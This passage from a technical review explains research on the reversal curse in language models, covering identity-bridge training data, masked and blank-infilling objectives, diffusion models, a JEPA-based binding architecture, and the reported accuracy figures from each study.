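Suppose the training data contains only the forward fact, which requires c to be at least 1. The norm is smallest, at 1, when c is 1 and the other three cells are zero. A nonzero g would raise it to 1 + |g|, so minimizing the norm keeps g at zero. When the question is about Bob's wife, Alice then gets the same score as every other wife. This is the core of the theorem that forward-only data leaves the reverse link at zero.

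The identity sentences require a and d to be at least 1 as well. If a, c and d are all 1, the norm depends on g as follows:

| Reverse entry g | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 |

The smallest table now has g = 1. All four cells are equal, so either name in the question raises the scores of both Alice and Bob, and the relation determines which of them scores higher by favouring wives or husbands. The full proof also covers the rest of the table and shows that g is positive and that Alice scores higher than every other candidate, including Bob.

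The proof covers only this very simple model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 100 randomly paired couples and plain identity sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", it never learned the reversals. It often copied the name in the question instead, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

They had more success with a different wording, which their theory treats as equivalent. The training data for each couple consisted of

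- "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", repeated six times;
- "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice";
- "The name of Bob is Bob".

The model can learn from the first two sentences that someone called Bob has a wife called Alice. The third links the name "Bob" to the same pattern. Reverse accuracy was nearly 50%, compared with about zero after training on the forward facts alone. A similar test with parents and children gave about the same result.

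The method is sensitive to its setup. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number, but only about 10% when names were three tokens long. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. It was 12% with weight decay at 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The researchers also kept the sentences about each couple in the same training batch.

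For the running example, the added sentences might be "The director of Daphne Barrington's film is Daphne Barrington" and "The title of 'A Journey Through Time' is 'A Journey Through Time'". Ma and colleagues did not test facts like these. Both the name and the title are longer than the names that gave poor results, so the method would probably need improvement before it worked here.

The identity bridge comes closer to teaching a rule than the other methods, because the model answers reverse questions without being trained on any of those facts in reverse. But its training data included bridge sentences for every couple in the test. To show that it had learned a general rule, the model would have to reverse facts about couples for whom it was trained only on the forward sentence. In the one-layer model, the bridge creates a separate reverse entry for each couple, which looks more like a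 second route that training builds by itself than a general rule. The result also fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must be trained to predict the missing name, since "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains it to predict "Alice".

The practical benefit is smaller than the theoretical one. To write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", a developer must know that "wife" is the inverse of "husband" and apply this to each couple. With the same knowledge, the developer could add "Bob's wife is Alice", which gives the model the missing fact directly.

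## Changing the training objective or the architecture

Researchers can also keep the training text the same and change what the model has to predict from it. Suppose the training program hides the name in the running example, leaving "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". To fill the gap, the model has to use the film's title to predict Daphne Barrington's name, just as it would for the reverse question. Next-token prediction on the same sentence never trains the model to do this.

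### Hiding the name

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reports an early test with GLM, a language model that can be trained by next-token prediction or by blank infilling. In blank infilling, the model restores a hidden stretch of text after reading the words on both sides. The researchers fine-tuned versions with 2 billion and 10 billion parameters on the invented celebrities. On reverse questions about name-first facts, both versions scored 0% with next-token prediction, but 88% and 74% respectively with blank infilling. The models and facts were the same, so the objective must have made the difference.

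It also matters how much of the text the program hides. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) explains why the older method of hiding a fixed share of tokens, often 15%, works badly. If the program hides each token with a 15% chance, it hides the whole of a four-token name only 0.15⁴, or 0.05%, of the time. The rest of the time, the model can use the visible part of the name as a clue. If the program instead picks a new share at random between 0% and 100% each time, it hides all four tokens 20% of the time.

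In a test with invented pairs of codes, reverse accuracy was 22% with the fixed share and 100% with the random share. The random share also gave 68% accuracy at naming a person from the birth date alone, a task on which reverse training had failed. However, this test included only 10,000 people, so fewer of them shared a date. The method was slow, and reverse accuracy kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. On real Wikipedia text, the gain was small. A 100-million-parameter model trained this way answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size.

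*Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) does this with ordinary left-to-right models. The method puts a copy of the document in the prompt with 5% to 95% of its tokens hidden, and trains the model to write out the full document. When the model writes "Daphne Barrington" at the start, the film is often already visible in the prompt. The table shows reverse scores for Llama-3.1 8B, measured as the percentage of the correct answer's words that appeared in the response. Neither method used paraphrases.

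| Facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, name first | 0.0 | 94.9 |
| Invented celebrities, description first | 2.7 | 92.3 |
| Invented biographies | 0.2 | 59.8 |
| Wikipedia articles on events of 2025 | 28.2 | 93.0 |

When the researchers replaced the partly hidden document with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from using the visible words as clues, not from more varied prompts. Each training step needed about twice the computation because the document appeared twice, but the model needed fewer steps.

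### What the model has to predict

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested which part of this training matters by comparing next-token prediction, Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning, and masked language modelling, in which the model predicts only the hidden words, using the text on both sides. Their four benchmarks were simple pairs of invented entities, comparisons such as the one between femp and glon, the invented celebrities, and the invented hierarchy of categories. In each, the training data included many facts in both directions but the test facts in only one.

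Models trained with next-token prediction scored close to zero on all four benchmarks. For three of these benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of reverse questions that models trained with the other two objectives answered correctly. For the last column, the researchers hid other words during training, but never the entity that the reverse question asks for.

| Benchmark | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, entity never hidden |
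|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pairs | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

So reading text in both directions is not enough. If training never hides Daphne Barrington's name, the model never has to predict it from the film. The two middle columns can't show which objective is better, because on the last two benchmarks the researchers used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) for one objective and Gemma-3 4B for the other.

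Another experiment showed the same effect without any reversal. The researchers trained a masked model on forward sentences but never masked the second entity, so the model always had it as input when predicting the other words. The model then scored 0% when asked to supply that entity, even in the forward direction.

The successful models had learned more than an association between two words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed the false sentence "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp".

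### One memory or two

A model that answers in both directions might store a fact as one two-way memory or as two one-way memories. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for signs of a shared memory in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations just before the model answered and measured the distance between those for the forward and reverse versions of each fact. The two versions were far apart, and in the masked language model, a fact was about as far from its own reverse as from unrelated facts.

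Even if the representations of a fact and its reverse are far apart, the model could be applying a reversal rule if the same shift always led from one to the other. To test this, the researchers subtracted the activations for the reverse fact from those for the forward fact. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. With masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same entity.

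These measurements are consistent with two separate memories but don't prove them. The forward prompt leads to a film title and the reverse prompt to a person's name, so the activations just before the answer would probably differ even if both answers came from one memory. The researchers also acknowledge that a linear probe can miss a more complicated rule. Their two methods also give conflicting results on one detail, since the distances suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by entity more strongly, while the probes suggest that masked language modelling does.

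Editing a stored fact would be a stronger test. If an edit to the forward version also changed the reverse answer, the two would have to share at least part of a memory. In earlier work on diffusion models, some edits worked in only one direction, which also suggests separate memories.

### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Masked diffusion models are trained from the start to restore hidden tokens. They generate text by filling in a row of hidden tokens over several steps, in any order. Jeon and colleagues argue that this training doesn't fully explain why these models do better on reverse questions. Learning to fill a gap before the film's title in a training sentence ("____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'") doesn't necessarily help a model fill the gap after it in the question ("The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is ____").

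They explain the transfer with a one-layer model. The support that a visible word B gives to a candidate A for the gap is

support = α × Y(A, B).

Y(A, B) is a stored weight for how strongly B suggests A, wherever the words are in the sentence. α is the attention weight, which controls how much B contributes to the prediction and depends on where B is relative to the gap. Training with the name hidden raises Y(Daphne, Journey). This is the cell in the Journey row and Daphne column of the earlier four-token table, and it stayed at zero under next-token training.

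Moving the gap changes α but not Y. For example, if Y is 10 and α is 0.6 in the training sentence but 0.3 in the question, the support for Daphne falls from 6 to 3, which may still be higher than the support for any other name.

Jeon and colleagues also prove that a small training step on the forward sentence reduces the loss on the reverse question, if only the stored weights for B change. The gradient, which gives the direction of the change, is α(p − e) for each prompt. Here p lists the predicted probability of every token, and e has a 1 for the right name and zeros elsewhere. The entry for the right name is negative in both gradients, and all the other entries are positive. The inner product of the two,

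α₁α₂ (p₁ − e) · (p₂ − e),

is therefore always positive, so a step that helps with one prompt also helps with the other.

The proofs assume that a word's position affects attention but not the information the word contributes. This holds for RoPE, the method that most modern language models use to encode position. The researchers also need a statistical assumption about the model's attention vectors to show that the question is likely to give enough attention to the film. They say nobody has established this assumption for practical models. The theory predicts whether reverse accuracy should rise or fall, but not the level it will reach.

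In their first experiment, the researchers trained one-layer diffusion and next-token models on pairs of letters that always came in the same order, within sequences of ten tokens. The diffusion model got 43.1% of reverse questions right and the next-token model got none. The researchers then changed only how the diffusion model encoded position. Reverse accuracy fell to 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the information each token contributes, and rose to 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adds a distance-based adjustment to attention. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the experiment changes the proposed cause directly.

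The evidence is less direct in larger models. After forward-only fine-tuning on facts from T-REx, the diffusion models LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B scored 81.5% and 35.0% on reverse questions, while none of three left-to-right models exceeded 2.8%. Dream's developers started from a left-to-right model, which may explain its lower score. During the forward-only fine-tuning, both diffusion models assigned increasing probability to the correct name on reverse questions, as the theory predicts.

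The theory is compatible with separate memories for the two directions. Y(Daphne, Journey) and Y(Journey, Daphne) are different weights, and hiding words at random trains both.

### Diffusion models are not immune

In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA-8B on facts of the form "A's parent is B". The model then correctly answered 92.0% of questions asking for A's parent but only 46.7% of those asking for B's child. For facts about companies and their chief executives, accuracy was 83.7% in the trained direction and less than 1% in the reverse direction.

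Their training procedure may explain much of this. The model first made three passes over the facts with parts of the text hidden at random, then 50 passes over questions with only the answer hidden. In that longer stage, it always had to produce B, never A. By Coda-Forno and colleagues' account, this should favour the forward direction. The remedy tried by He and colleagues was to hide whole names at once and add some reversed facts and practice with inverse relations. This raised the 46.7% to only 49.8%, and every reverse score for chief executives stayed below 4%.

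Results on famous Chinese poems are also mixed. In *Large Language Diffusion Models (2025)*, LLaDA-8B produced the line before a given one 42.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-4o. But it produced the next line only 48.8% of the time, compared with 82.7% for GPT-4o. LLaDA's two scores are close more because its forward recall is weak than because its reverse recall is strong.

### Binding a person's two roles together

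*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, by Boshi Wang and Huan Sun, attributes the reversal curse to how transformers represent people and things. Wang and Sun suggest that the model forms one representation of Daphne Barrington in the lower layers, which process her name, and another in the upper layers, which predict it, and that it fails to bind the two as one person.

They first tested transformers that represented each person or thing with a single learnable vector instead of a name. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object. The training data gave facts about one group in both directions and about another group in only one. They then tested the models on the missing reversals and scored them by mean reciprocal rank. The correct answer scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

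The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 with ordinary training and no reversed copies of the test facts. They had learned a rule and applied it to new facts. This is an exception to the premise that training on "A is B" does not make A more probable after B. It also means that Coda-Forno and colleagues' requirement, that a model must be trained to predict the missing entity from the other one, does not hold for every kind of model.

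But when Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, standard transformers scored 0.0%. They then tried a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design Yann LeCun proposed. Its lower layers turn a name into a vector, and its upper layers predict the answer's vector rather than its words. Training rewards predictions that are closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. The same lower layers produce the vector for Daphne Barrington whether she is the subject or the answer, so both roles share a representation.

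With one lower and one upper layer, this model scored 0.864 on missing reversals. With three lower and 18 upper layers, it scored only 0.230. Wang and Sun attribute the drop to entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. Suppose two people's names activate patterns u and v in a layer, and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for their representations. A training step of size η changes the first person's representation by

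−η‖u‖²g₁ − η(u · v)g₂.

The second term is interference from the other person. It disappears only if the two patterns don't overlap, and they are likely to overlap when the people share a first name or surname. Replacing part of the model with a memory layer, which can give each name its own small set of units, improved the scores considerably. Adding a memory layer to a standard transformer that predicted words did not help, so the shared representation was still necessary.

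Wang and Sun acknowledge that they built much of the solution into the model by hand. They had to know where in the model the representation of each entity would form, and the memory layer relies on every name belonging to exactly one entity. The model also chooses from a fixed set of entities instead of generating text.

### Chaining stored facts without writing them out

Wang and Sun also tested whether a model that can reverse facts can use them in longer deductions. Suppose the training text states that X equals 5, Y equals 3, and X plus Y equals Z. The last equation trains the model to produce Z from X and Y, but a question about Z's value starts from Z. A model that can reverse the equation can store "Z equals 8" during training and use it to work out further values.

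The researchers built puzzles of about 400 to 6,500 facts, in which the unknown number was three steps from any known value and many of the paths were broken. Their model learned the facts in its weights, while OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had all the facts in their prompts and could reason at length. Their model was more accurate than both, and its lead grew with puzzle size. Standard transformers that had to rely on stored facts failed.

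The researchers examined ten of Gemini's errors. Seven came from guesses that it had not checked thoroughly, two from invented facts and one from a copying error. None involved a mistake in arithmetic. A model that searches thousands of facts in writing has many chances to make mistakes.

The comparison is narrow, though, with only 20 puzzles of each size, so one puzzle changes a score by five percentage points. Wang and Sun trained their model on about 100,000 variables to teach it this kind of deduction, whereas the two general models, both from 2025, had no special training. The result shows that a model can do some multi-step work while it learns, leaving less to do when it answers, but it doesn't show that stored knowledge is generally better than written reasoning.

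### Would better storage make the search unnecessary?

Once training has taught the model to get from the film to Daphne Barrington, it can answer a single reverse question by naming her directly, without a chain of thought. Chaudhry and colleagues' model named 28 people in its search for one free-diver, while Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning let a smaller model answer most questions of the same kind directly. The work moves from answering to training, and the chain of thought no longer grows with the number of possible people.

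Written reasoning would still help a model combine facts, and might become more useful, since the model could use each new reverse link as a step. To work out where the director of "A Journey Through Time" was born, the model would go from the film to Daphne Barrington, then to her birthplace. None of these studies measured how much written reasoning adds after such training.

None of these methods has been shown to work at frontier scale. The successful tests used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and Wang and Sun's models were far smaller. Masked fine-tuning is probably the easiest method to try on a larger model, because it keeps the architecture and left-to-right generation. But it only helps with documents trained on this way, so facts the model learned earlier by next-token prediction would need further training or a search.
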